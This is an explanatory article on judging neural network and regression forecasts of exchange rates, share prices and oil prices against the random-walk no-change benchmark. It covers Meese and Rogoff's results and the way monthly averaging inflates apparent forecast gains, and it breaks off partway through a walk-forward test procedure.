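# Testing Neural Network Forecasts Against the Random Walk

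## Why the random walk is the forecast to beat

A random walk is a series whose past doesn't help predict its next change. Exchange rates, share prices and some interest rates come close to this, so the obvious forecast of next month's value is today's value. Economists use that forecast as a benchmark, and any proposed method for forecasting currencies or share prices has to produce smaller errors than the benchmark does on data that weren't used to build the method. This became standard practice after Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, found that the leading theories of exchange rates failed this test, which is now applied to neural networks as well.

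### The terms of the comparison

Write y(t) for the value of a series in month t. For exchange rates and share prices, y(t) is usually the logarithm of the price, so that the difference between two values is close to a percentage change. A random walk without drift follows the rule

y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is a shock that averages zero and that the past of the series does not help to predict. A random walk with drift adds a constant d, the average change per month:

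y(t) = d + y(t−1) + e(t)

Under these rules, the forecast made in month n for h months ahead is y(n) without drift and y(n) + h·d with drift, where the forecaster estimates d from past changes. The version without drift is the no-change forecast, which sets every future value equal to the last observed one. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a guide to demand forecasting, lists "naive forecast" as a synonym. Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that this flat line marks the middle of the possible outcomes, because rises and falls look equally likely, and does not mean that the series will stand still.

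Month n is the forecast origin, the date at which someone makes the forecast using only what was known then. The horizon is the time from the origin to the date forecast, here mainly one, six or twelve months. An out-of-sample evaluation uses data that played no part in fitting the model or choosing its settings. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* describes the procedure: hold back part of the data while choosing and estimating the model, forecast the part held back, and look at the errors. This matters because a good fit to the past is easy to get. Exchange-rate regressions, for example, fitted the 1970s reasonably well before anyone used them to forecast.

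The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. Take each of the N forecasts F at a given horizon, subtract the actual outcome A, square the difference, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (F − A)² ]

Squaring gives large errors heavy weight, so one error of 10% counts as much as a hundred errors of 1%. The RMSE of the no-change forecast is the typical size of the change over h months. Dividing a model's RMSE by it gives the RMSE ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the model has a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast.

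A neural network is a flexible function that a computer fits to past data. It turns a list of numbers, say the last twelve monthly changes in a currency and the current gap between two countries' interest rates, into a single forecast. It does this through one or more layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed bent curve, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The forecast is a weighted sum of the units' results plus a constant. To set the weights, the computer starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps that shrink the squared errors on the historical data. Because the curves are bent, a network with enough units can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outcome, while a linear regression can fit only a straight line. The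 drawback is the number of weights. A network with thirteen inputs and one layer of ten units has 151 numbers to estimate, and fifty years of monthly data contain 600 observations.

### How fast the error grows

The change over h months is the sum of h monthly changes. If the monthly changes are independent and have the same variance, the variance of their sum is h times the variance of one change, and its standard deviation is √h times as large. The expected RMSE of the no-change forecast therefore grows with the square root of the horizon.

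Rogoff (1999), in *Monetary Models of Dollar/Yen/Euro Nominal Exchange Rates*, puts the standard deviation of monthly changes in the yen/dollar and mark/dollar rates generally between 2.4% and 3.5% after 1974. With a round figure of 3%, the no-change forecast's RMSE is 3% at one month, 3% × √6 = 7.3% at six months and 3% × √12 = 10.4% at twelve. For such a currency, a model's twelve-month RMSE of 9% is good and 12% is bad, but either number means little without the no-change figure for comparison.

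Nau works through a daily example, the dollar price of a euro from January 1999 to August 2009. The last value was 1.418, so the random walk forecast for every later day is 1.418. Daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, which becomes 0.035 over twenty business days, so the 95% interval for the rate four weeks ahead runs from 1.350 to 1.486. When he measured volatility only from January 2008 onwards, the interval widened to between 1.306 and 1.530, but the forecast stayed at 1.418. A change in volatility affects the likely size of the forecast's error but gives no reason to change the forecast.

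The square-root rule holds only for a random walk, and *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990) found that applied forecasters were ignoring this restriction. If a series tends to return to a stable average, as an unemployment rate may, the no-change error levels off at long horizons. If changes tend to continue in the same direction, the error grows faster than the rule implies. Comparing the actual errors at one and twelve months is a simple first check on how close a series is to a random walk.

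### What it saves to estimate nothing

The no-change forecast is easy to produce because it requires only the latest observation, which for a market price is public immediately. It also has no parameters to estimate and so avoids estimation error, a larger advantage than it may seem.

Suppose a regression with k coefficients correctly describes the monthly changes and explains a share R² of their variance. A forecaster who knew the coefficients would cut the no-change forecast's mean squared error by that share. A real forecaster has to estimate them from T months of data, and the estimation errors add roughly k/T times the variance of the unpredictable part. The no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate, so on average even the correct model beats it only if R²/(1 − R²) exceeds about k/T. With five coefficients and 45 months of data, the break-even R² is 10%. With 500 months it is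 still 1%.

In discussing their own results, Meese and Rogoff thought that exchange rates probably did not follow a random walk exactly, but that a nearly correct restriction still tends to improve forecasts.

Even estimating a drift, the simplest addition to the no-change forecast, can make it less accurate. *Prediction intervals*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, gives the standard error h steps ahead as σ√h for the no-change forecast and σ√(h(1 + h/T)) for the forecast with a drift estimated from T observations, where σ is the standard deviation of one step. If the true drift is zero, estimating it from 45 months of data makes the standard error of a twelve-month forecast about 13% larger. Estimating the drift improves the forecast only when the true drift is larger than σ/√T. For a currency with σ = 3% a month and 45 months of history, that is 0.45% a month, or more than 5%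 a year. Actual drifts can be small next to the noise. In Nau's euro series, the average daily change over 2,669 days was only 0.6 of its standard error.

By contrast, Nau finds that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by an average of 0.57% a month from 1950 to 2009, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. By the same formula, a drift of that size is worth estimating with about 54 months of data.

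### Why traded prices leave little to predict

The reasons so far apply to any series that is hard to forecast, but for prices in a liquid market there is also an economic one. If traders could tell that a currency would be worth 5% more in a month, they would buy it today and push the price up until most of the expected gain had gone. The remaining price changes are reactions to news, which nobody can predict. The Nobel Prize organisation (2013) explained random walks in prices this way in its popular summary of that year's economics award.

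Louis Bachelier stated and tested the random walk model for speculative prices in 1900, but economists ignored his work for about sixty years. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, recounts how evidence accumulated in the 1950s and early 1960s that share prices behaved much like random walks, and how economists then felt obliged to explain it. In 1965, Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* derived from a general model of price changes that next period's change is uncorrelated with earlier ones. It then extended the result to prices that rise by a constant average percentage.

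Efficient pricing is a weaker condition than a strict random walk. It makes the market what Fama calls a "fair game", in which no trading rule based on available information has an expected return above the normal return for its risk. A strict random walk also requires price changes to be independent and to have the same distribution over time. Markets violate this requirement, since turbulent months cluster together. But a point forecast depends only on the average change, so the no-change forecast can remain unbeaten even when volatility is predictable.

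Even if a market is a fair game, the best forecast is not quite no change. Investors want to be paid for bearing risk, so risky assets have to rise faster on average than safe ones, and this premium may vary over time in a partly predictable way. Currencies also earn interest. In *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (working paper 2004, published 2005), Engel and West point out that the textbook theory of efficient markets contradicts a random walk in exchange rates. If American interest rates are higher than foreign ones by some percentage, traders who do not mind risk will hold both currencies only if they expect the dollar to fall by that percentage.

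The random walk remains a strong benchmark because this effect is small. An interest gap of 3% a year implies an expected currency move of 0.25% a month, one twelfth of a monthly standard deviation of 3%. Even if the theory held exactly and gaps of that size were typical, the gap would explain less than 1% of the variance of monthly changes. It matters more at longer horizons, because the expected change grows in proportion to the horizon h while the noise grows only with √h. At twelve months the expected move is 3% against noise of 10.4%. The random walk is therefore harder to beat at one month than at twelve, and the efficient-pricing argument is strongest over short horizons.

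This reasoning does not cover series that nobody trades, such as inflation, but a no-change forecast can still be a sensible standard for them. Lunsford and West (2023), in *Random walk forecasts of stationary processes have low bias*, found that forecasts from a driftless random walk were not systematically too high or too low, even for series that tend to return to a fixed average. The one-month changes in a sample add up to the last value minus the first, so dividing by the number of forecasts gives a very small average error. Low bias does not guarantee a small RMSE, and a model ought to beat the no-change forecast easily on a series that returns quickly to its average.

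### A price can follow its fundamentals and still look like a random walk

It is tempting to conclude from an unpredictable exchange rate that money, interest rates and output have no influence on it. Engel and West's result is that this does not follow. They study models in which an asset price is a discounted sum of current and expected future fundamentals, the economic variables that determine the asset's value. In the simplest version

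s(t) = (1 − b) · [ x(t) + b·E x(t+1) + b²·E x(t+2) + … ]

where s is the logarithm of the exchange rate, x is the fundamental, E marks what people expect in period t, and b is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the future gets. Their theorem states that s comes arbitrarily close to a random walk as b approaches 1, provided that at least some shocks to the fundamentals are permanent.

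With b = 0.98 and quarterly data, the current quarter has a weight of 2% in the discounted sum of expected fundamentals, and half of the total weight falls on quarters more than eight years ahead. Temporary movements in the fundamentals, which a forecaster can predict, therefore have little effect on the sum. It changes mainly when expectations of the permanent part are revised, and those revisions are unpredictable.

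One of their examples can be worked out fully. Let the change in the fundamental carry over from quarter to quarter with coefficient φ, so that Δx(t) = φ·Δx(t−1) + ε(t), where ε is a fresh shock. Solving the model gives

Δs(t) = [φ(1 − b)/(1 − bφ)] · Δx(t−1) + [1/(1 − bφ)] · ε(t)

The first term is what a forecaster could know a quarter earlier, and its coefficient shrinks to zero as b approaches 1. The coefficient on the new shock does not shrink. With φ = 0.5, a value that Engel and West consider realistic for exchange-rate fundamentals, the formula gives these figures:

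| Discount factor b | Share of the variance of the next change that is predictable | Lowest possible RMSE ratio | Quarters of data needed to detect the serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 0.96 | about 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 0.998 | about 1,600 |
| 0.98 | 0.013% | 0.9999 | about 39,000 |

The figures of 55 and 1,600 quarters (400 years) come from Engel and West, and the rest follows from the same model. Although the fundamental causes every movement of the exchange rate in this economy, no forecasting method, however flexible, could show a gain over the no-change forecast on any existing data set.

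The size of b has to be estimated. In the standard monetary model, b depends on how strongly the demand for money reacts to interest rates, and the published estimates that Engel and West collect imply a quarterly b of 0.97 to 0.98. They get similar numbers from a model in which central banks raise interest rates when their currency weakens. If a central bank raises rates by one percentage point when its currency is 10% weaker than its target, b is about 0.975.

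Engel and West also looked for evidence of this mechanism. If exchange rates reflect expectations of future fundamentals, they should help predict fundamentals, even though fundamentals do not help predict exchange rates. In quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against six currencies, exchange rates helped predict fundamentals at the 5% significance level in 9 of 36 tests, and at the 10% level in 3 more. None of these 12 results was for Canada or Britain. Engel and West call the link modest and grant that their results also fit an explanation in which exchange rates mostly follow unobserved shocks that are themselves random walks.

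Nason and Rogers (2008), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: A Generalization*, later extended the result to a wider class of open-economy models. Kano, in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model*, objects that a discount factor of one in a complete two-economy model implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that the data contradict. The mathematics of the theorem is not in dispute, but how much of the observed unpredictability it accounts for is still an open question.

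### Meese and Rogoff's test

Economists were optimistic about their exchange-rate models in the early 1980s, when Meese and Rogoff ran their comparison, two decades before Engel and West's result. Governments had let the major currencies float in 1973, economists had since proposed several theories of what moved them, and regressions based on those theories fitted the data well. Meese and Rogoff tested whether the models could also forecast exchange rates.

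They took monthly data from March 1973, the start of floating, to June 1981, for the dollar against the mark, the yen and the pound and for a trade-weighted dollar, an average over the currencies of ten trading partners. Three models stood for the theories, and all three fit inside one regression:

s = a₀ + a₁(money gap) + a₂(income gap) + a₃(short-term interest gap) + a₄(expected inflation gap) + a₅(US trade balance) + a₆(foreign trade balance) + u

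Each gap is the American figure relative to the foreign one, the trade balances are summed over time, and u is the error. The flexible-price monetary model assumes that exchange rates keep the price of goods equal across countries, and it uses only the first three gaps. The sticky-price model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. The third model, by Peter Hooper and John Morton, also includes the trade balances. Meese and Rogoff compared these models with several that used only past exchange rates, with a system of regressions in which every variable depends on the past values of all the others, and with the forward rate, the price at which banks agree today to exchange currencies later.

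Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the 45 months of data up to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the data for December 1976, estimated every coefficient again and made new forecasts, repeating this each month to the end of the sample. Because they forecast the logarithm of the rate, they could read the errors as percentages and compare them across currencies.

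Meese and Rogoff gave the models an advantage. Forecasting next November's exchange rate from a regression on money, income and interest rates requires next November's values of those variables, and they supplied the actual values, which no real forecaster could have had. They wanted to rule out the defence that the theories were sound and failed only because their inputs were hard to predict.

Even so, no model in the main comparison had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon, except the forward rate for the mark at twelve months. The next table gives the no-change errors, in per cent, beside the twelve-month error that the square-root rule implies from the one-month figure. The last column shows the best of the three theories in a variant that used price levels instead of money and income. Meese and Rogoff report that this variant gave similar results to the original versions.

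| Exchange rate | No change, 1 month | No change, 6 months | No change, 12 months | 12 months by the square-root rule | Best theory, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 | 11.0 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 11.58 | 18.31 | 12.8 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 6.45 | 9.96 | 8.9 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 6.09 | 8.65 | 6.9 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast won, but it was still inaccurate. Its error on the yen a year ahead was 18.3%, which makes it of little use to an importer. At twelve months, the best theory's RMSE ranged from 1.09 times that of the no-change forecast for the trade-weighted dollar to 1.23 times for the pound. At one month, the best theory tied with the no-change forecast on the yen and was slightly worse on the pound.

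All four no-change errors grew faster than the square-root rule implies, the yen's by a wide margin, so currencies in these years tended to keep moving in one direction for many months. Adding a constant trend did not exploit this, and the random walk with drift did much worse than no change on the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. Part of the excess growth in the trade-weighted dollar's errors comes from monthly averages, which create apparent momentum where none exists.

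Meese and Rogoff tried hard to overturn their result. They changed the definition of money, the measure of expected inflation and the method of estimation. In separate tests, they began the forecasts in November 1978 and ended them in November 1980. They also scored the forecasts by average absolute error and got nearly the same ranking. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they imposed a grid of values for the main coefficients, taken from theory and earlier studies, instead of estimating them. No combination on the grid beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months, so it is hard to blame the failure on noisy estimates alone.

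Some models in the search did beat the no-change forecast. With past inflation standing in for expected inflation, two of the theoretical models had a lower RMSE for the mark at one month, by 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points, but they lost at longer horizons. The Hooper–Morton model won by 2 points for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, and the random walk with drift won by about half a point for the pound at six and twelve months. The largest gain came from regressing the detrended yen on its own past values, with one particular rule for choosing how many past months to include. The gain was 1.5 points at six months and 4.8 at twelve, which would cut the twelve-month error from 18.3% to about 13.5%, an RMSE ratio of 0.74.

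A paper that reported only that regression would have been striking. But Meese and Rogoff had tried six such techniques on raw and adjusted data for four exchange rates, and none of the others beat the no-change forecast for the yen. When they combined forecasts in pairs, some pairs beat the no-change forecast at one month, but no pair did so for more than one currency. A long search through unhelpful models would produce scattered wins like these.

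The sample was also small. It ran from November 1976 to June 1981, which gives 55 separate one-month changes but fewer than five separate twelve-month spans. Meese and Rogoff could make 44 twelve-month forecasts, but each shared eleven months with the next, so one long swing in the dollar decided a large share of them. The four exchange rates were not independent either, since the dollar was on one side of each, and the mark, yen and pound made up almost half of the trade-weighted basket. The evidence for any ranking at twelve months is therefore thin, including the one that puts the no-change forecast first.

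Meese and Rogoff ran no formal significance test, because the one available to them required independent errors, and the errors of overlapping forecasts are not independent. They argued that they did not need one, because a model whose error is larger than the no-change error cannot be significantly better under any test. This supports the claim that the models showed no improvement, but it does not establish that the no-change forecast was significantly better than the models, and Meese and Rogoff did not say that it was. The result is sometimes reduced to the slogan *exchange rates are unforecastable*, which goes further than either claim. *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* objects that even the finding of no improvement holds only for scores based on the size of the error.

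The finding still held in 1999, when Rogoff wrote that models had beaten the random walk in particular periods but that such results generally "wilt under sustained out-of-sample testing", at least at horizons up to a year. The theories did somewhat better at two to three years, but economists were still arguing about whether that improvement was real.

Meese and Rogoff noted that they had made no attempt to allow for non-linear relations, which left one possible explanation untested. Every theory they tested was a linear regression, in which a given interest gap has the same effect whatever else is going on. Economists later had a concrete reason to suspect non-linearity. Rogoff describes work in which the cost of shipping goods leaves a band around the exchange rate that would equalise prices between two countries. Inside the band it does not pay to ship goods, so the rate can wander, but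 outside it trade pulls the rate back. A linear regression averages the two regimes and estimates a weak pull everywhere, whereas a neural network can in principle learn a flat stretch with a slope on either side, without being given the edges of the band. Engel and West cite a warning from the economists Lutz Kilian and Mark Taylor that non-linear models may well forecast better, but that the improvement will be difficult to detect out-of-sample.

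## Choosing the right no-change forecast

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes that on series close to a random walk, complex models mostly follow the series as the no-change forecast does, and often improve on it by only a few per cent. Small differences in how a forecaster defines the no-change benchmark can change the result by as much, and one common choice can lower the RMSE ratio by more than a quarter even when the model has no forecasting skill.

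### Drift, logarithms and seasons

For exchange rates, the version without drift is the better default because the drift is usually too small to be worth estimating. Share indices can have a drift large enough to matter. *Selection of future events from a time series* analyses the monthly means of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, from January 1900 to December 2000. The index grew more than a hundredfold, about 0.4% a month, and rose in 58.6% of the months. Someone who predicted a rise every time would have been right equally often while knowing nothing about any particular month. A network with a directional accuracy of 58% on this series has therefore learned nothing useful about timing.

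The estimated drift of a random walk is the last observation minus the first, divided by the number of changes between them. It depends on only two observations, so moving the start of the sample can change it noticeably. Anyone running a comparison should decide whether to include drift before seeing the test results. The drift version won some of Meese and Rogoff's comparisons and lost others badly, so choosing afterwards would make it easier to find a benchmark that a model can beat. If theory gives no clear answer, it is safest to report both versions and count a win only against the better one.

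Taking logarithms does not affect the no-change forecast, since the exponential of today's logarithm is today's value, but it does affect the score. A 10% error is $10 when oil is at $100 a barrel and $2 when it is at $20, so if errors are squared in dollars, the first counts 25 times as much as the second. In logarithms they count the same. *Forecasting Commodity Prices* (2021) uses logarithms for this reason. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in the Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, fit their models in logarithms because the errors are then closer to symmetric, and convert the forecasts back to levels.

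If the logarithm of a price follows a driftless random walk with normal shocks, converting the no-change forecast back to a price gives a value slightly below the average future price, because a price that doubles gains more than a price that halves loses. When monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, the gap after a year is about 0.5%, which hardly matters, but at 10% it is about 6%. Interest rates can be zero or negative, so forecasters usually leave them in percentage points. The model and the benchmark need to be in the same units.

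A seasonal series needs another kind of benchmark. The seasonal no-change forecast sets next December's value equal to last December's. Suppose that a monthly series is a random walk with shock variance σ² plus a fixed seasonal pattern, and that the pattern differs by g between the month of the forecast and the month it is for. For horizons h up to twelve months, the expected squared errors are

plain no-change: hσ² + g²

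seasonal no-change: 12σ²

The seasonal version is better when g² is larger than (12 − h)σ², which means a seasonal gap of more than 3.3σ one month ahead and 2.4σ six months ahead. At twelve months the two forecasts are identical, since both equal today's value. A third version is often better than either at short horizons. It starts from today's value and adds the average change between the same two calendar months over the past K years. Its expected squared error is hσ²(1 + 1/K), which with ten years of data is only 10% more than that of a forecast made with the exact seasonal pattern. Retail sales, electricity use and consumer prices without seasonal adjustment need a benchmark of this kind. Exchange rates and share prices rarely do, because traders would buy ahead of any regular seasonal rise.

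### The historical average for returns

Many forecasts of share prices are forecasts of the return, the percentage change over the next month or year. A no-change forecast of the price is a return forecast of zero, but the usual benchmark in this literature is the historical average, the mean of all returns up to the forecast origin. For log returns, this benchmark is equivalent to a random walk with drift in the log price, with the drift re-estimated at every origin.

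The choice matters more as the horizon lengthens. With the S&P 500's average rise of 0.57% a month and standard deviation of 4.2%, a forecaster who knew the average and nothing else would score as follows against the no-change forecast, if returns were independent:

| Horizon | RMSE ratio | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.99 | 1.8% |
| 6 months | 0.95 | 10% |
| 12 months | 0.90 | 18% |

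A network has a constant term and will learn the average return from its training data, so an R² of 10% against the no-change forecast at twelve months can look impressive even when the network is much less accurate than the historical average. Conversely, when the history is too short to estimate the average precisely, a model can beat the historical average merely by shrinking its forecasts towards zero.

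### How averaging makes a random walk look predictable

The choice of benchmark has its largest effect on monthly series that are averages of daily values, as many published series are. If a price is 100 through February and the first half of March, then jumps to 104 and stays there, its monthly average is 100 in February, 102 in March and 104 in April. The averages rise by 2 twice in a row, as if the price had momentum, although it moved only once.

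Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, dealt with the general case. If the daily series is a random walk, each daily shock enters two successive changes in the monthly average, partly in its own month and partly in the next. Neighbouring changes are therefore correlated. With n days in a month the correlation is

(n² − 1) / (2(2n² + 1))

which is 0.249 for 21 trading days and approaches 1/4 as n grows. A lecture note from San José State University recommends avoiding the problem by using values from a fixed point in each interval, such as the last day.

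A correlation of a quarter is large by the standards of this field. Regressing this month's change on last month's gives a coefficient near 0.25 and an R² of about 6%. Using the whole history of monthly averages raises the R² to 6.7%, for an RMSE ratio of 0.97 at one month. A neural network given only past monthly averages can easily learn this pattern and beat the no-change forecast based on those averages, even though the underlying series is unpredictable.

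### The error of each benchmark

The gain is much larger for a forecaster who also uses the daily data. Suppose the daily series is a random walk, each month has n days, and the target is the average of the daily values in the month h months ahead. Let V be the variance of the change over one full month.

Start with the last daily value at the forecast origin. Its error contains every shock between the origin and the target month, which is h − 1 full months of shocks and a variance of (h − 1)V. It also contains the shocks within the target month, but only in part. A shock on the first day affects every value in the average and has weight 1. A shock on the second day has weight (n − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n on the last day. When n is large, the average of these squared weights is 1/3, so the target month adds V/3:

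error variance of the last daily value = (h − 1)V + V/3 = (h − 2/3)V

The last monthly average has the same error plus one more, because it is already out of date at the origin. It differs from the last daily value by the shocks of the month just ended, with weights rising from 0 on the first day to (n − 1)/n on the last. Their squares also average 1/3. These shocks are independent of all the later ones, so their variance simply adds:

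error variance of the last monthly average = (h − 2/3)V + V/3 = (h − 1/3)V

If a currency's monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, a no-change forecast of next month's average has an RMSE of 1.7% when it uses the last daily value and 2.4% when it uses the last monthly average. Using the last daily value lowers the mean squared error by V/3 at every horizon, where V is the variance of monthly changes, but this is a smaller share of the total at longer horizons.

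| Horizon | Cut in mean squared error, many days | Cut with 21 days | RMSE ratio with 21 days | Direction right, 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 46% | 0.73 | 74% |
| 6 months | 5.9% | 5.5% | 0.97 | 58% |
| 12 months | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.99 | 55% |

The last column gives the share of months in which the last daily value is on the same side of that month's average as the next month's average. If the price ended March above its March average, April's average will probably be higher than March's. Forecasting the direction of the next change this way is right in three cases out of four, without any data from the month being forecast.

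Published figures for the one-month gain vary a little. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, derive the exact formula for any n. With 21 trading days it gives a 46% reduction in mean squared error, which their abstract rounds to "up to 45 percent". The gain approaches 50% only in a month with very many days. With 21, the first day's shock is a noticeable part of the month, and the last daily value misses all of it. McCarthy and Snudden quote 44% from Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, but the formula gives that number only for a month of twelve or thirteen trading days. McCarthy and Snudden's simulation of a random walk is consistent with 46%, since its RMSE ratio is 0.73 and 0.73 squared is 0.53. Their text calls this a 17% reduction in RMSE, but a ratio of 0.73 is a 27%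 reduction. The two-point difference between 44% and 46% has no practical importance. Confusing mean squared error with RMSE would matter more, since the same gain is 46% in one and 27% in the other.

Averaging accounts for most of the excess growth in Meese and Rogoff's no-change errors for the trade-weighted dollar, and so for most of the apparent momentum in that series. For monthly averages, the formula gives a multiplier from one month to twelve of √(11⅔ ÷ ⅔) = 4.2, rather than √12 = 3.5. The resulting twelve-month error is 8.3%, close to the actual 8.65%. Averaging does not explain the momentum in the mark, the yen and the pound, for which Meese and Rogoff used end-of-month rates.

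### Which benchmark exchange-rate studies used

McCarthy and Snudden surveyed the papers on exchange-rate forecasting published or accepted up to 2023. They found 19 that forecast period averages of effective exchange rates, which measure a currency against a trade-weighted basket, and 18 that forecast period averages of bilateral rates, between two currencies. All 37 used the last period's average as the no-change forecast and fitted their models to averages. Only five, all on bilateral rates, used real-time data, meaning data as they stood when each forecast would have been made. The survey also lists 101 studies that forecast nominal bilateral rates on a particular day. These did not have the problem of an averaged no-change forecast, because they compared their models with the last rate on a particular day.

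Part of the reason was that official sources publish many effective rates only as averages. McCarthy and Snudden built daily series for four kinds of rate: nominal bilateral rates against the dollar, real bilateral rates, which adjust for the difference in consumer prices, and nominal and real effective rates. For each month from January 2004 to September 2022, they assembled the data a forecaster could have had at the end of that month. Consumer prices come out with a delay of a month or more, so they extended the price series at the latest known inflation rate. They used only the trade weights available by then.

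*Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* then forecasts the monthly average for 83 countries with simple regressions of the exchange rate on its own last value, re-estimated each month on at least ten years of data. One version uses monthly averages as inputs, and the others use month-end or daily values. The table gives the one-month results for the versions with month-end or daily inputs. A country counts as a win if the model's mean squared error was significantly lower than the benchmark's at the 5% level.

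| Exchange rate | RMSE ratio, last daily value to last monthly average (median country) | Countries where models beat the last monthly average | Countries where models beat the last daily value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | 74–80% | 3–4% |
| Real bilateral | 0.87 | 77–81% | 19–31% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 49–54% | 28–37% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 52–65% | 41–56% |

For nominal bilateral rates, the same forecasts beat one benchmark in about three quarters of countries and the other in only 3–4%, which is no more than chance would produce in a test at the 5% level. The ratio of 0.76 is also close to the 0.73 of a pure random walk. On this evidence, the currencies that people trade against the dollar behave like random walks over a one-month horizon.

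Models have more success with effective rates, beating the correct benchmark in up to 56% of countries for real effective rates (McCarthy and Snudden round this to "up to fifty per cent" in their abstract). Real rates include consumer prices, which move slowly and aren't traded, so some predictability there doesn't conflict with efficient markets. Predictability in nominal effective rates is more surprising, because a basket of rates that are all unpredictable from the same information should itself be unpredictable. The bilateral rates therefore probably contain small predictable movements, which may be easier to detect in a basket, where the dollar's own swings mostly cancel out.

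For real bilateral rates, up to 31% of countries had a significant result, but the typical country gained nothing from the regression. Measured against the last monthly average, the median RMSE ratio was 0.87 to 0.88 for the better models and 0.87 for the last daily value. At twelve months the models were level with the last daily value or slightly worse. McCarthy and Snudden got similar results for the countries that kept flexible exchange rates throughout, so pegged currencies do not drive the findings.

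### What happened to the oil-price forecasts

Oil is a clear case of a published success that depended on the benchmark. The real price of oil is the dollar price adjusted for American consumer prices, and researchers usually measure it as a monthly average. In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian reported that models could beat the no-change forecast at horizons up to a year, cutting mean squared error by up to 25% at one month and 24% at three. But their no-change forecast was the last monthly average. If daily prices follow a random walk, using the last daily price instead would by itself cut the one-month error by 46%.

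Benmoussa and colleagues tested this on West Texas Intermediate, the main American grade of crude oil, using forecasts from 1992 to 2018 and the data as they stood at the time. Their models included regressions on past prices and larger systems with oil production, inventories and an index of world economic activity. They also tried forecasts from futures, contracts that fix a price today for delivery later. They fitted everything first to monthly averages, as earlier researchers had, and then to month-end prices. The table gives some of their mean squared errors (not RMSEs) relative to the error from using the last monthly average as the forecast.

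| Forecast of the monthly average | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last daily price, if oil were a random walk | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Last daily price, actual data | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Regression on past monthly averages | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Regression on past month-end prices | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Month-end futures prices | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

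The last daily price performed almost exactly as the random walk formula predicts. Its 4% gain over the last monthly average was statistically significant even at twelve months, so the choice of benchmark can change a test's result even at horizons where the difference looks negligible.

Switching the inputs to month-end prices greatly improved the regressions at one month, but no estimated model then beat the last daily price by a significant margin at horizons of a year or less. Only the futures prices did, at twelve and 24 months. The regression on month-end prices had a mean squared error about 6% below that of the last daily price at six and twelve months, which might be a real gain too small to confirm. However, Benmoussa and colleagues chose the number of past months in it by trying 1 to 24 and keeping the best performer, so some of the 6% comes from the search. The best regression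 used twelve past months with averages but only two with month-end prices, so the longer regression was probably modelling much of the effect of averaging.

Later work supports this. Ellwanger and Snudden found that at one month, every existing forecast that had beaten the last monthly average did worse than the month-end price. *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2025) replicated Baumeister and Kilian's study and found no consistently significant gains over the month-end price at short horizons. Again, only futures did better, and only at longer horizons. Snudden is an author of all these studies and of the Australian paper, so they are not independent confirmations, but readers can check the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

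For commodities with a futures market, the futures price is worth adding as a second benchmark. *Forecasting Commodity Prices* compared futures with the no-change forecast for eight commodities from 2000 to 2021, using month-end prices and horizons of one to twelve months. Futures were more accurate on average, most clearly for gold and natural gas, and the improvement exceeded ten per cent for some commodities and horizons. They improved little on the no-change forecast for copper, wheat and maize. For real commodity prices, the article recommends a further benchmark in which the price gradually returns to its past average.

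Some series have no daily version. American refiners report what they pay for imported oil only as a monthly figure, so Benmoussa and colleagues estimated a month-end value by multiplying the previous month's refiner price by the ratio of the latest West Texas Intermediate closing price to its average in that previous month. This estimate cut the one-month mean squared error by 29% compared with the last monthly average. If no related daily price exists, a forecaster can add a quarter of the latest monthly change to the last monthly average. When the daily price follows a random walk, this removes about 6% of the one-month mean squared error, which is nearly all the reduction possible using past averages. A network trained on the same averages should have to beat this forecast.

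## Laying out the out-of-sample test

After choosing the benchmark, a forecaster has to decide which data the network may use at each date. The standard design is a walk-forward test, the month-by-month procedure that Meese and Rogoff used for their regressions. The forecaster also has to choose the network's settings, such as the number of units and the length of training, using data that are not used to fit the weights or compute the final score.

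### The procedure step by step

1. Write down the target series, the horizons and the benchmark before seeing any test results.
2. Divide the data by date into a training period, a validation period and a test period, in that order.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the network's weights on the training period and forecast the validation period. Keep the setting with the smallest validation error.
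4. Forecast from the first origin of the test, and record the no-change forecast from the same origin.
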